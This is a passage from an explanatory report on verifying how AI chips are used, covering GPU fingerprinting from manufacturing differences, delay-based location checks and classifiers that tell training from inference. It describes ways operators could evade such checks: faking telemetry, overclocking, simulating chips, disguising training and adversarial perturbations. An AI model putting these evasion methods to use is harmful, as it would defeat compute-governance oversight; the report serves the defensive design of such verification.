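# Hardware Fingerprints for Verifying AI Chips, and the Threat from Universal Adversarial Perturbations

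## What a verifier of AI computing needs to know, and what a hardware fingerprint is

Hardware fingerprinting means recognising a device, or the work it is doing, from physical traits such as timing, temperature or power draw. Several research groups propose using it to check how organisations use their AI chips without relying on those organisations' own reports. Engineers also use fingerprinting to tell radio transmitters apart, but researchers have found that a single added signal can make the identifying program give wrong answers most of the time. Whether AI chip fingerprints can be trusted depends partly on whether they share this weakness.

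Interest in such checks comes from rules that depend on how much computing is used. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Proposed treaties would go further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training, with verification as a key part because the parties do not trust each other. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the technical and governance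 tools for a deliberate slowdown do not yet exist.

Verifiers look at chips because data and algorithms, which developers also need, are easy to copy and hide. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that computing hardware, as a physical asset, is the easiest of the three to place under controls that others can check.

The verifier is the outside party that checks whether a rule is being kept. It may be a domestic regulator, another state or an international body. The operator owns or runs the monitored chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring large training runs, calls the operator the "Prover" and assumes that it will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant. Under this assumption, the verifier only has to make cheating detectable, not impossible. The verifier should worry most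 about disguises that produce ordinary-looking readings, since a disguise that sets off alarms is of little use to such an operator.

### The verifier's questions

A verifier may want to know which chip it is checking, where the chip is, what the chip is doing, and how much computing it has done. Researchers treat these as separate problems. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying chip location, verifying workloads and classifying workloads as separate open areas.

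Lawmakers are closest to legislating on the question of location. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require advanced AI chips to be tracked so that smugglers cannot move them to China. The tracking could use inspections of facilities, statements by companies, or signals from the chips themselves. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill was one of three on chip security being considered for the Senate's defence authorisation act in mid-November. The US chip industry's trade association has called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them.

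A signal-based check measures delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a server's message comes back after two milliseconds, whatever answered it is within 300 kilometres. But *whatever answered it* is the difficulty. An operator could ship the chip abroad and leave another device behind to reply. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, start from this problem: the "where" question has no reliable answer until the verifier has settled the "which" question. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip on which most AI training runs.)

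A verifier needs to know what a chip is doing because rules often treat training and inference differently. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, while inference runs a finished model to answer requests. The same chip can do either, so a data centre that claims to be serving customers might be training a new model.

The amount of computing then follows from the other answers. As a rough example, suppose a rule forbids unapproved training above 10^25 operations and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A forbidden run needs about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 29 days. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier accounts for 97 per cent of them, about 216,000 are left over each month, and a forbidden run using only those hours would take more than two and a half years. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this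 approach compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

This calculation is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. If the count missed ten thousand chips, or the verifier mistook a month of training for inference, there would again be room for the whole run. Many sites could also pool their leftover computing capacity, so Scher and Thiergart think verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

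Recent proposals extend the accounting from training runs to everything a company computes. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sketches the ledger this would need, in which each entry records the GPU-hours of one workload. Lifland points out that the obvious way to evade nearly any such scheme is to do the prohibited work on hardware that nobody effectively monitors.

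Hardware fingerprints cannot answer some of a verifier's questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking that declared uses of computing comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Physical measurements can help show that a known data centre is doing only what its operator declares. They cannot find a data centre the verifier doesn't know about, because the verifier has nowhere to attach a sensor. They also cannot show whether a declared model is dangerous. As Shavit notes, training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

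### Fingerprints, serial numbers, keys and hashes

A hardware fingerprint is a physical pattern that lets someone recognise a device or what it is doing. The pattern comes from how the chip is built or behaves rather than being assigned, so the verifier has to measure it.

A serial number, by contrast, is a label the manufacturer chooses. It is convenient for keeping a register, but anyone who can read it can copy it, so on its own it proves very little about the chip that reports it.

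An attestation key, which is a secret number stored inside the chip, is much stronger. The chip uses the key to compute replies that only a holder of the secret could produce, and the key never leaves the chip in normal use. But the operator has the chip in its possession, possibly for years. Tee and Happel observe that Nvidia's Confidential Computing, the security system that holds these keys, is not designed to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. An operator who extracted a key could use it to make a different device pass for the original. A fingerprint has the advantage that there is no stored secret to steal, so the operator would have to reproduce the behaviour of the silicon.

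The drawback is that two measurements of the same chip never agree exactly, so a fingerprint can only match to a degree, whereas a cryptographic reply is either right or wrong. Someone must decide how close a match has to be to count, and any threshold they choose has some rate of error.

Researchers in this field also use the word "fingerprint" in two senses other than the one used here. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that sit on a data centre's cables and compute cryptographic hashes of everything that goes in or out. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data, and changing even one bit of the data gives a completely different string. An auditor can later ask the operator for the original data and check that it produces the recorded hash. The match is exact and doesn't depend on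 the physical peculiarities of a chip. Shavit uses "fingerprint" for copies of a model's internal numbers that chips would save during training.

### From a physical trace to a decision

All hardware fingerprinting follows the same steps. A sensor records a physical quantity that varies with the chip or its work. Software reduces the recording to a list of numbers, called features. A decision rule turns the features into a verdict, and the verifier responds to it.

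The table shows this chain for Tee and Happel's chip-recognition method and for a method of checking declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the second method on one Nvidia H200 chip.

| Step | Recognising a chip (Tee and Happel) | Checking declared work (Kimpson) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical source | Manufacturing differences that affect the order in which parts of the chip reach a shared counter | The electric current that the chip draws |
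| Sensor | A program that runs on the chip itself | A probe clamped to the supply, read about 200,000 times a second |
| Features | The list of counter values | 25 numbers for each five-second window |
| Decision rule | The closest list on the register | A score for how unlike the permitted work the window is, with a threshold |
| Response | Accept or reject the chip's identity, and use the reply time to judge its location | Raise an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold |

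A verifier needs to consider what the operator controls at each step. Many monitoring schemes rely on telemetry, the readings of power, temperature and utilisation that a chip reports about itself. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that an operator can fake these readings or replay old ones. They prefer power draw because an outsider can observe it without the operator's cooperation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) goes further and assumes that both the chip and the computer around it may be untrustworthy. It looks for signs of use in the timing of test computations.

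An outside probe protects the recording, but the operator can still influence the current being measured through its choice of software. In Kimpson's set-up, the verifier owns the probe and the operator cannot touch it, but the operator may run any software it likes.

The last two steps set the balance between false alarms and missed violations. Kimpson sets the threshold so that 5 per cent of windows in a separate recording of permitted work exceed it. That rate would be far too high if every flagged window led to an inspection. But if false flags were independent, three or more would occur in only about one in 860 sets of five windows. The windows in the continuous monitor overlap, so false flags tend to cluster, and requiring several flags reduces false alarms by less than this figure suggests. A verdict on five seconds of current is far from enough to support an accusation.

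### Learned classifiers and direct comparison

Decision rules come in two broad types. To see the difference, suppose a verifier registers two chips by timing the same two small tasks on each. Chip A takes 10 units of time on the first task and 20 on the second, and chip B takes 14 and 12.

One way to identify a later reading is to compare it directly with the register. The verifier adds up the differences between the new timings and each chip's stored ones, picks the chip with the smaller total, and rejects the reading if that total exceeds some limit, say 4.

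The other way is a learned classifier, a program that assigns labels by a rule fitted to labelled examples. The verifier collects many readings from A and B, and the fitting procedure finds whatever pattern separates them. Suppose the resulting rule subtracts the first timing from the second and labels the reading A if the difference is above 4, and B otherwise. Here is how the two methods handle three new readings.

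| New reading | Distance to A | Distance to B | Direct comparison | Classifier's score | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 (chip A, normal conditions) | 2 | 10 | A | 8 | A |
| 15 and 25 (chip A, running hot) | 10 | 14 | No match | 10 | A |
| 30 and 40 (a chip not on the register) | 40 | 44 | No match | 10 | A |

The classifier handles heat better than the direct comparison, which rejects a genuine chip when it is hot. The classifier has learned a relation between the two timings that holds when both slow down together. But it also accepts an unfamiliar chip, with the same score as a typical reading from A, because it has only two labels and no option for "neither". Designers can add an extra class or a separate test for unfamiliar inputs, but they have to anticipate the need.

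The AI-chip proposals include both types. Tee and Happel compare distances and use no machine learning, partly so that people can see why two fingerprints match. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) fit a classifier to more than 1,400 labelled records, including records of training disguised as something else. Kimpson's method, a signature check, falls in between. Its software learns the rule only from examples of permitted work and flags anything that looks unlike them.

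Learned classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that make the classifier give a wrong label. Ordinary noise pushes a score up about as often as down, so its effects largely cancel, but a deliberate change can push every feature in the direction that moves the score towards the wrong label. If the input were only two timings, the change would have to be fairly obvious, but with thousands of numbers, each can shift by less than the normal noise and the shifts still add up to a different label. A classifier can therefore be very accurate on honest data and still be easy to fool deliberately, so a verifier can infer little about its resistance to attack from its accuracy. A perturbation usually has to suit the particular input, but a universal adversarial perturbation works on most inputs without being recomputed. Researchers have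 shown this kind of attack against radio identification.

### Which chip, or which work

A device fingerprint identifies an individual chip, while a workload fingerprint identifies what a chip is doing. Both can use the same sensor. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives two requirements for a device identity: it must stay stable for one piece of silicon over time and across operating conditions, and it must differ between pieces of silicon in a way the verifier can check. For a workload fingerprint, by contrast, differences between individual chips are a nuisance. Training should be recognizable on any chip of the same type, and preferably with any model, which is why Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on models that were not used to fit it.

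The operator also cheats differently against each kind of fingerprint. Against a device fingerprint, it wants one chip to pass for another, perhaps so that the real one can leave the country. Against a workload fingerprint, it wants training to pass for permitted work while keeping the training useful. An attack or defence that works for one kind is only weak evidence about the other, so each kind needs its own verdict. Radio identification has something in common with both, because it recognises devices but uses learned classifiers to do so. Tee and Happel recognise chips by plain distance, whereas the classifiers of Gargiulo and Kulp and of Rahman and Tajdari recognise workloads.

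## Recognising an individual AI chip from manufacturing differences

No factory can make two GPUs of the same model exactly alike. Some transistors on one chip switch slightly faster, or leak slightly more current, than their counterparts on another. *ClusterBench* (2026) explains that this variation changes the clock frequency a chip can reach and the current it leaks, and that the chip's power management turns both into a difference in speed. A GPU has to stay within a power limit, so a chip that leaks more has less power left for useful work and has to run at a slower clock.

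The differences are large enough to matter to people who run large computing clusters. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, measured more than 90 per cent of the GPUs in five large clusters. The chips within each cluster were the same model, yet their performance varied by 8 per cent on average. In one cluster of 416 GPUs, running time correlated strongly with clock frequency (−0.97) and more weakly with temperature (0.46). Some chips at the same temperature differed by 10 per cent. The results were much the same across days and times of day, so temporary conditions were not the main cause.

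A difference between chips can help identify one only if it is larger than the variation between measurements of the same chip. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik et al., 2025) measured both. Across more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs in working data centres, the time for an identical matrix multiplication varied by 1.64 to 14.04 per cent, depending on the hardware and its surroundings. When a multiplication was repeated 1,000 times on a single GPU, the time still varied by 0.98 to 6.46 per cent. *GEM* (Wawdhane, Kumar and Das, 2026) found that the fastest of 128 Nvidia L40 GPUs handled 27.7 per cent more work than the slowest, and that a gap of up to 7.7 per cent persisted for a week among the eight GPUs in one server. *PACER* (2026) cites earlier studies that found consistent differences between GPUs and very little variation within one, but *PRISM*'s results suggest that the variation within one GPU can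 be larger.

Overall speed is still a poor fingerprint, because it is only one number. Suppose chips differ by up to 14 per cent and repeated readings of one chip differ by 1 per cent. A verifier could then distinguish about 14 levels of speed, and in a fleet of 20,000 chips, more than a thousand would share each level on average. The operator can also change overall speed through cooling and power settings. To recognise one chip among thousands, the verifier needs many measurements that depend on small differences inside the chip.

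### Physically unclonable functions

A physically unclonable function (PUF) identifies an individual chip by its random manufacturing differences. It takes an input, called the challenge, and returns an output, called the response, that depends on those differences.

One well-known design, the arbiter PUF, sends a signal down two paths designed to be the same length, and a small circuit at the end records which copy arrives first. The challenge selects the sections of wire that make up the two paths, and each challenge yields one bit. Tiny differences in the wires and transistors determine which copy arrives first, so another chip of the same design gives a different string of bits. Heat slows both paths together, so it changes the result much less than it would change the timing of a single path. The review *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored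 AI Model Integrity* (2026) describes the general principle that a PUF amplifies random variation within the chip and suppresses noise from the environment.

To identify a chip by its PUF, the verifier must first record the chip's responses to a set of challenges. Later, the verifier repeats one of the challenges and compares the new response with the stored one. On the chip, the response exists only while the circuit is running.

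"Unclonable" means that nobody, including the manufacturer, can deliberately build a second chip with the same responses. Someone with a good enough software model of the chip might still be able to predict those responses.

Ansari cites a proposal that suggests PUFs for securely identifying AI chips and adds that their security and feasibility need more research. However, a purpose-built PUF has to be part of the chip's design, so this method would exclude chips without one. Several research groups have therefore looked for behaviour in ordinary GPUs that can identify individual chips.

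### Fingerprinting GPUs from a web page

*DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022), the first work to exploit manufacturing differences between identical GPUs in this way, was motivated by privacy concerns. It showed that a website could use these differences to track a visitor's computer without cookies.

A GPU contains many execution units that work in parallel. DrawnApart has the GPU draw a handful of points at once. One point needs a lot of calculation and the rest need almost none, so the total drawing time depends on the unit that receives the slow point. DrawnApart repeats the drawing with a different slow point each time. The graphics software tends to assign points to units in the same order, so the list of timings reflects the units' relative speeds. Some versions give several units slow points at once, so the timings also reflect how much the units slow each other down.

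In the laboratory, Laor and colleagues tested 88 devices in nine groups of near-identical machines. They used a random forest, a learned classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify which machine in a group had produced a given list of timings. The table gives the best result for seven of the groups.

| Devices | Number | Accuracy by chance | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
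| Desktops with Nvidia GTX 1650 | 10 | 10.0% | 95.8% |
| Desktops with Intel HD 2500 | 10 | 10.0% | 93.0% |
| Desktops with Intel HD 4600 | 23 | 4.3% | 63.7% |
| Desktops with Intel UHD 630 | 15 | 6.7% | 55.5% |
| Apple Mac mini M1 | 4 | 25.0% | 73.1% |
| Samsung Galaxy S20 phones | 6 | 16.7% | 92.7% |
| Samsung Galaxy S8 phones | 6 | 16.7% | 36.7% |

Accuracy was above chance for every group but depended heavily on the type of GPU, so a good result on one type is weak evidence about another.

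An experiment with swapped parts supports the claim that the signal comes from the silicon. The researchers swapped the hard drives of two computers, and the classifier still identified each computer correctly. They then put the drives back and swapped the processors, which contained the GPUs, and the classifier's labels moved with the processors.

Outside the laboratory, volunteers installed a browser extension that collected about 370,000 fingerprints from 2,550 devices over seven months. New devices kept joining, so the researchers could not refit a classifier for each one. Instead they trained a neural network to turn each list of timings into a vector (a shorter list of numbers), with vectors from the same device close together. With one earlier collection from each device to compare against, the nearest vector belonged to the right device 5.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.05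 per cent by chance. With ten earlier collections, accuracy rose to 9.2 per cent. Combined with ordinary browser data, the method lengthened the typical time for which a site could track a weekly visitor from 17.5 to 28 days. That makes it a privacy concern when used by advertisers, but it is too unreliable for a verifier because it still misidentifies the device about nine times in ten.

The stability results matter more to a verifier than the peak accuracy. Over 24 days, accuracy on 21 desktops stayed above chance and fell slightly in the Chrome browser. Temperatures between 26.4 and 37 °C made no difference, but restarting the machines did. On the group with Intel HD 2500 graphics, a classifier fitted before a restart was only 50.3 per cent accurate afterwards, because some machines kept their fingerprints while others had fingerprints that changed greatly at every restart. A browser update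 also cut accuracy, from about 90 to about 60 per cent. The fingerprint depends on both the silicon and the software that sends work to it, so a verifier would also have to control the software version.

### From timings to races

Laor and colleagues also built a prototype that is more direct than timing a drawing. The GPU's parallel workers all try to take a lock that only one can hold at a time, and the program records the order in which they succeed. The prototype took 150 milliseconds, compared with 8 seconds for the drawing method, and reached 98 per cent accuracy on ten desktops.

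In *LockedApart* (2025), Laor and Oren extended this idea to WebGPU, a newer browser interface that lets web pages run general calculations on the GPU. Their method needs no drawing or clock. On four identical phones, it was 310 times faster than DrawnApart and 1.8 times as accurate. On six desktops with Nvidia GPUs, it was 16 times faster and up to 1.5 times as accurate. They have not yet studied how the fingerprints change over time.

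Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, used a shared counter instead of the lock. Their classifier identified the right device out of 500 with 70 per cent accuracy. They analysed more than two million fingerprints and reported that accuracy stayed stable under various device conditions, which is more encouraging than DrawnApart's result after restarts.

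All of these methods use learned classifiers and were tested on consumer devices. Tee and Happel used the shared counter on data-centre chips, without a classifier.

### Tee and Happel's protocol

Tee and Happel want to identify chips even if an operator with long physical access has extracted the stored keys. They want the method to run as ordinary software, without changing how the chips are made or adding measuring equipment. Their protocol has two phases.

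The first phase, registration, takes place before the chip is sold. The verifier generates random numbers, called seeds, then runs the fingerprinting program on the chip with each seed and stores the results.

The second phase, verification, takes place at intervals for as long as the chip is in use. The verifier's server sends the chip a seed that it has not used before. The chip runs the program with that seed and returns the result. The server then compares the result with its records and checks how long the reply took.

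The seed prevents replays. If the verifier always asked for the same fingerprint, an operator could record the answer once and have an ordinary computer repeat it after the chip was gone. A new seed makes the old answers useless, provided the operator cannot predict the seeds or record the responses to all of them in advance. Recording them all looks impractical if only the chip can produce its responses. At 2.9 seconds a run, one chip would need nearly 400 years to cover the roughly four billion values of a 32-bit number.

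The program is a long series of races. An Nvidia GPU has more than a hundred processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, which all run the program at the same time. In each round, the seed determines which thread (a single strand of the program) represents each block and how long that thread waits before starting. Each competing thread then reads a shared counter and adds one to it. The hardware lets only one thread do this at a time, so the number a thread reads shows its place in the race. The blocks also pause at regular intervals to synchronise. After many rounds, the program joins all the numbers into one list, which is the fingerprint.

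The seed sets the same delays on every chip, but small differences between chips affect which signal reaches the counter first. The table shows a simplified example with three blocks, two races and two registered chips.

| | First race (blocks 1, 2, 3) | Second race (blocks 1, 2, 3) | Distance from the new response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A, on the register | 0, 1, 2 | 4, 3, 5 | 2 |
| Chip B, on the register | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 5, 4 | 8 |
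| New response | 0, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 5 | |

The distance is the sum of the differences, as in the earlier example with two timings. The new response differs from chip A's record only in the first race, where blocks 2 and 3 swapped places, so the verifier concludes that the response came from chip A.

The verifier decides using that comparison alone. Tee and Happel's design has no learned classifier, so an attacker has no fitted model whose mistakes they could study. This difference affects whether the radio attack carries over. The verifier can also add a new chip just by storing its responses.

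### The test on 24 chips

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs from a cloud service. On each chip, they ran the program ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For every chip and seed, they used eight runs as the registration record and the other two as later checks, and they repeated the analysis for the possible ways of dividing the runs.

| Check | Correct chip identified | 95% confidence interval |
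|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match from two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

Runs on the same chip usually gave similar lists, but occasionally one was very different. These outliers explain why identification from a single run was wrong about once in 80 attempts, and why a second run helped so much, since two bad runs in a row are rare. In a further test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints on the same chip, which is necessary for protection against replays.

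These are strong results for a first attempt, and much better than DrawnApart's on most of its devices. But the confidence intervals reflect the number of runs, all of which came from the same 24 chips, so they give little idea of how often two chips in a batch of 100,000 would look alike.

The test was also easier than a verifier's real task. Every response came from a registered chip, and the program only had to choose the nearest of 24. A real verifier usually knows which chip should be answering and must decide whether the response is close enough to accept. It needs a cut-off that accepts the genuine chip's occasional outliers but rejects chips it has never seen. Tee and Happel show that responses from the same chip are mostly much closer to each other than to responses from other chips, so a workable cut-off seems plausible. They do not report how often such a cut-off would accept a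 wrong chip or reject the right one.

### Using the reply time to check location

Recognising individual chips is meant to make location checks trustworthy. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes checks based on signal delay in more detail. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a one-way trip of 3 milliseconds puts the chip at most 600 km from the server. Measurements from several servers in known places, called landmarks, each give a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

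IAPS prefers this to satellite positioning, where the chip would report its own coordinates. Cheap equipment can fake the satellite signals, and data centres often block the real ones. Faking a shorter delay is harder. An operator can always make a reply late, but this only makes the chip look as if it might be further away.

An operator might make replies arrive sooner than the verifier expects by using a private fibre link, which avoids the detours and congestion of the public internet. The verifier can guard against this by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. Many honest chips will then fail the check, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that covered 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. Based on some trials with real delay data, IAPS expects that chips close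 to a landmark might fail to prove it more than half the time under this stricter assumption.

Export controls need less precision, because the verifier only has to show that a chip is not in a forbidden country. A late reply leaves the chip's location unproven, so the operator gains nothing by delaying it. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system for this purpose would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The system would need more landmarks near borders, and it would still need proof that the right chip had replied, which IAPS's design gets from a stored key.

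Replacing the key with a fingerprint makes it much harder to estimate distance from the delay. In an ordinary location check, the chip does very little computing before it replies, so nearly all of the delay is travel time. In Tee and Happel's protocol, the chip computes for about 2.9 seconds before replying. The verifier has to subtract this computing time, and any uncertainty about it makes the distance estimate less certain.

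Tee and Happel give no figure for how much the running time varies, so suppose, for illustration, that it varies by 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds. In that time, light can make a round trip to a point about 4,350 km away. A chip could therefore be that much further away than the verifier believed, and the extra delay would pass for a slow run. For signals sent through optical fibre, the distance would be 2,900 km. To keep the error below 300 km at the speed of light, the verifier would have to know the running time to within 2 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent.

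A spread of 1 per cent is not a pessimistic guess, since the matrix multiplications that Golden and colleagues repeated on one GPU varied by about 1 per cent at best and more than 6 per cent at worst. Those tasks were much shorter than 2.9 seconds. A run of that length would average out some of the fluctuation, but not slower changes such as a chip warming up.

The fingerprint and the timing have to be part of the same exchange. If the verifier timed a quick message and asked for the fingerprint afterwards, a nearby device could answer the message while the real chip computed its fingerprint in another country.

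A shorter program would help more. Laor and colleagues' prototype took 150 milliseconds, and a 1 per cent spread in that time corresponds to about 225 km. Nobody has shown that such a short run can distinguish large numbers of data-centre chips, and Tee and Happel expect each check to need more fingerprints as the number of chips grows.

### What remains untested

Tee and Happel call their program a proof of concept and name three matters that need more research: scale, stability and security.

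Whether the method scales depends partly on whether fingerprints remain distinct across many thousands of chips, where even rare errors would produce a steady flow of false alarms. It also depends on how long registration takes. Checking each chip once a day for five years without reusing a seed would require 1,825 seeds. At eight recorded runs per seed, as in the test, registration would occupy each chip for nearly 12 hours before sale. Weekly checks would reduce this to less than two hours. Either might be acceptable for a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, but two runs per check or more fingerprints per chip would increase the time.

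Stability is the most pressing of the three, because the manufacturer registers the chip at the factory and every later check takes place after someone has switched it off, transported it and installed it in a different server. Tee and Happel have not tested whether fingerprints survive this, a range of temperatures or years of heavy use. If their fingerprints changed after a restart as often as DrawnApart's did, the verifier would reject many genuine chips. Hohentanner and colleagues' results give some reason to think that fingerprints based on races for a counter are more stable, but those results came from a different program, which ran in web browsers.

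There is currently no sound theoretical basis for predicting how a fingerprint might drift as the chip ages, because its exact physical cause is unknown. Tee and Happel refined their program by trial and error because the inner workings of Nvidia's GPUs are secret, and Laor and colleagues could not establish exactly which physical differences DrawnApart was detecting. If fingerprints do drift, Tee and Happel suggest that the verifier could model the drift and correct for it, or register each chip under several sets of conditions, which would further lengthen registration.

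The method is secure only if the operator cannot produce the right response in time without the chip. Tee and Happel identify two ways this could fail. The operator might make the program finish sooner, for example by running the chip at a higher clock speed than normal, and use the time saved to cover a greater distance. In a 2.9-second run, saving 1 per cent of the time would allow an extra 4,350 km, the same distance as in the earlier example. Or the operator might simulate the chip well enough to compute its responses on other hardware. Tee and Happel have tested neither. They expect that showing the method is secure would take several rounds in which experts try to break it and its designers repair it, preferably with inside knowledge from the manufacturer.

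They also propose a defence that does not depend on any single program being secure. The verifier could develop many fingerprinting programs and keep some secret, so that an operator who had defeated all the known ones would still risk facing an unknown one at the next check. The obstacle is again registration. The verifier needs an earlier response from each chip for comparison, so it would have to run even the secret programs on every chip before sale, or get trusted access to the chip later.

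## Learned classifiers that tell AI training from other work

After identifying a chip, a verifier still has to find out what the chip is doing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent research explains that GPUs behave differently under different kinds of work, so a verifier can tell training from harmless uses, such as physics simulations and graphics rendering, without reading what is on the chip. Two studies from 2026 attempt this with learned classifiers, one using telemetry and the other using a probe outside the chip.

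### Why training leaves a physical trace

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model computes an output from a batch of examples. In the backward pass, the software works out how changing each of the model's internal numbers, called weights, would affect the error. The optimiser update then changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

A model with a single weight of 3 multiplies its input by 3, so the forward pass turns an input of 2 into 6. If the right answer was 5, the squared error is 1. The backward pass calculates that the error rises at a rate of 4 per unit of weight. With a step size of 0.1, the update subtracts 0.4 from the weight, and the output for the same input becomes 5.2.

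In a real model, the weights form large matrices, and each phase loads the chip differently. For *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded GPU power ten times a second during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and 405 runs of inference. They explain that a typical layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one for the layer's weights and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. In their recordings, the forward pass appears as a short burst of high power, and the backward pass is longer and more variable.

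The optimiser update moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic. One optimiser examined in *Demystifying BERT* (2021) read four times as much data as the whole model contains while performing few operations. As a rough example, suppose a model has 8 billion weights and each training step uses 4,096 tokens (pieces of words). At about two operations per weight per token, the forward pass takes 6.6 × 10^13 operations and the backward pass twice as many. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second finishes the forward pass in 0.16 seconds and the backward pass in 0.33. Adam, a common optimiser, then reads or writes seven numbers for each weight, or 112 gigabytes if each number takes two bytes. An H200's memory can move about 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so the update takes at least 23 milliseconds, although the arithmetic alone would take only about a millisecond. Most of the chip's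 arithmetic units are therefore idle for that short part of each half-second step.

During inference, a GPU draws 80–90 per cent of its rated power while reading a prompt and 40–60 per cent while generating the answer one token at a time, according to *From Servers to Sites* (2026). Reading a prompt is the part of inference most like training, because it is a forward pass over many tokens at once.

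Training on many chips adds another pattern to the power draw. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) includes a power recording of eight servers training a model with 70 billion weights. The power follows a square wave because the GPUs repeatedly draw less while they wait for results from one another.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that no disguise can remove the extra work of the backward pass, which makes training about three times as energy-intensive as inference on the same number of tokens. But a verifier measures watts and doesn't know how many tokens the chip has processed. A chip training on 1,000 tokens a second does about as much arithmetic as one processing 3,000 prompt tokens a second. The ratio of arithmetic to data movement doesn't reliably identify training either. Of the 286 non-training settings they tested on one type of GPU, 101 had a ratio within the range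 of training. A verifier therefore also has to look at how the load changes over time.

### How a random forest decides

Both studies use random forests, the classifiers that DrawnApart used to tell computers apart in the laboratory. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as "does the current dip at regular intervals?", and each path through the questions ends in a label. Fitting selects the questions that best separate the labelled examples.

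A single tree tends to memorise chance details of its examples. A forest reduces this by fitting hundreds of trees, each to a different random sample of the examples. Each question in a tree can use only a random selection of the features. If 300 of 400 trees vote for training, the score is 0.75.

The forests work in two stages. The first decides whether the work is AI, and the second separates training from inference. In the second stage, Rahman and Tajdari leave out absolute levels of power and memory use, which vary between chips and models, and rely on patterns over time. Combinations of features matter, since a simpler method that adds up the features with fixed weights was 89.8 per cent accurate on their data, compared with 98.2 per cent for the forest.

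### Readings from the chip itself

Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data passing in each direction between the GPU and its host computer. Nvidia's GPUs already provide these readings, and collecting them did not measurably slow the work.

The dataset covers 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 for data centres. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as simulations, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The software divided the readings into short windows and calculated 166 features for each.

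The classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate on runs not used to fit it when given 30-second windows, and almost as accurate with 5-second windows. It recognised 98.9 per cent of AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work as training.

Even with these error rates, most flags can be false when few chips are used for forbidden training. Suppose 100 of a data centre's 10,000 chips are secretly used for training. One round of checks would flag 99 of them, along with about 303 chips doing permitted work, so three-quarters of the flags would be false. Repeating the check doesn't help if one kind of permitted work resembles training, because the classifier will keep flagging it.

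Accuracy also depends on the hardware used to fit the classifier. A classifier fitted on one type of data-centre GPU was consistently more than 90 per cent accurate on another, but classifiers fitted on a consumer GPU often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips. Classifiers fitted on eight of the nine GPU models and tested on the remaining one were always more than 99 per cent accurate on undisguised work. A verifier should therefore collect examples from several types of chip, which is not difficult. However, all nine models were Nvidia products and no run used more than eight GPUs, so the results may not carry over to other makers' chips or to training runs that span many servers.

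### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The probe senses changes in the current through the magnetic field they produce. It provides one signal instead of nine, but takes about ten million readings a second.

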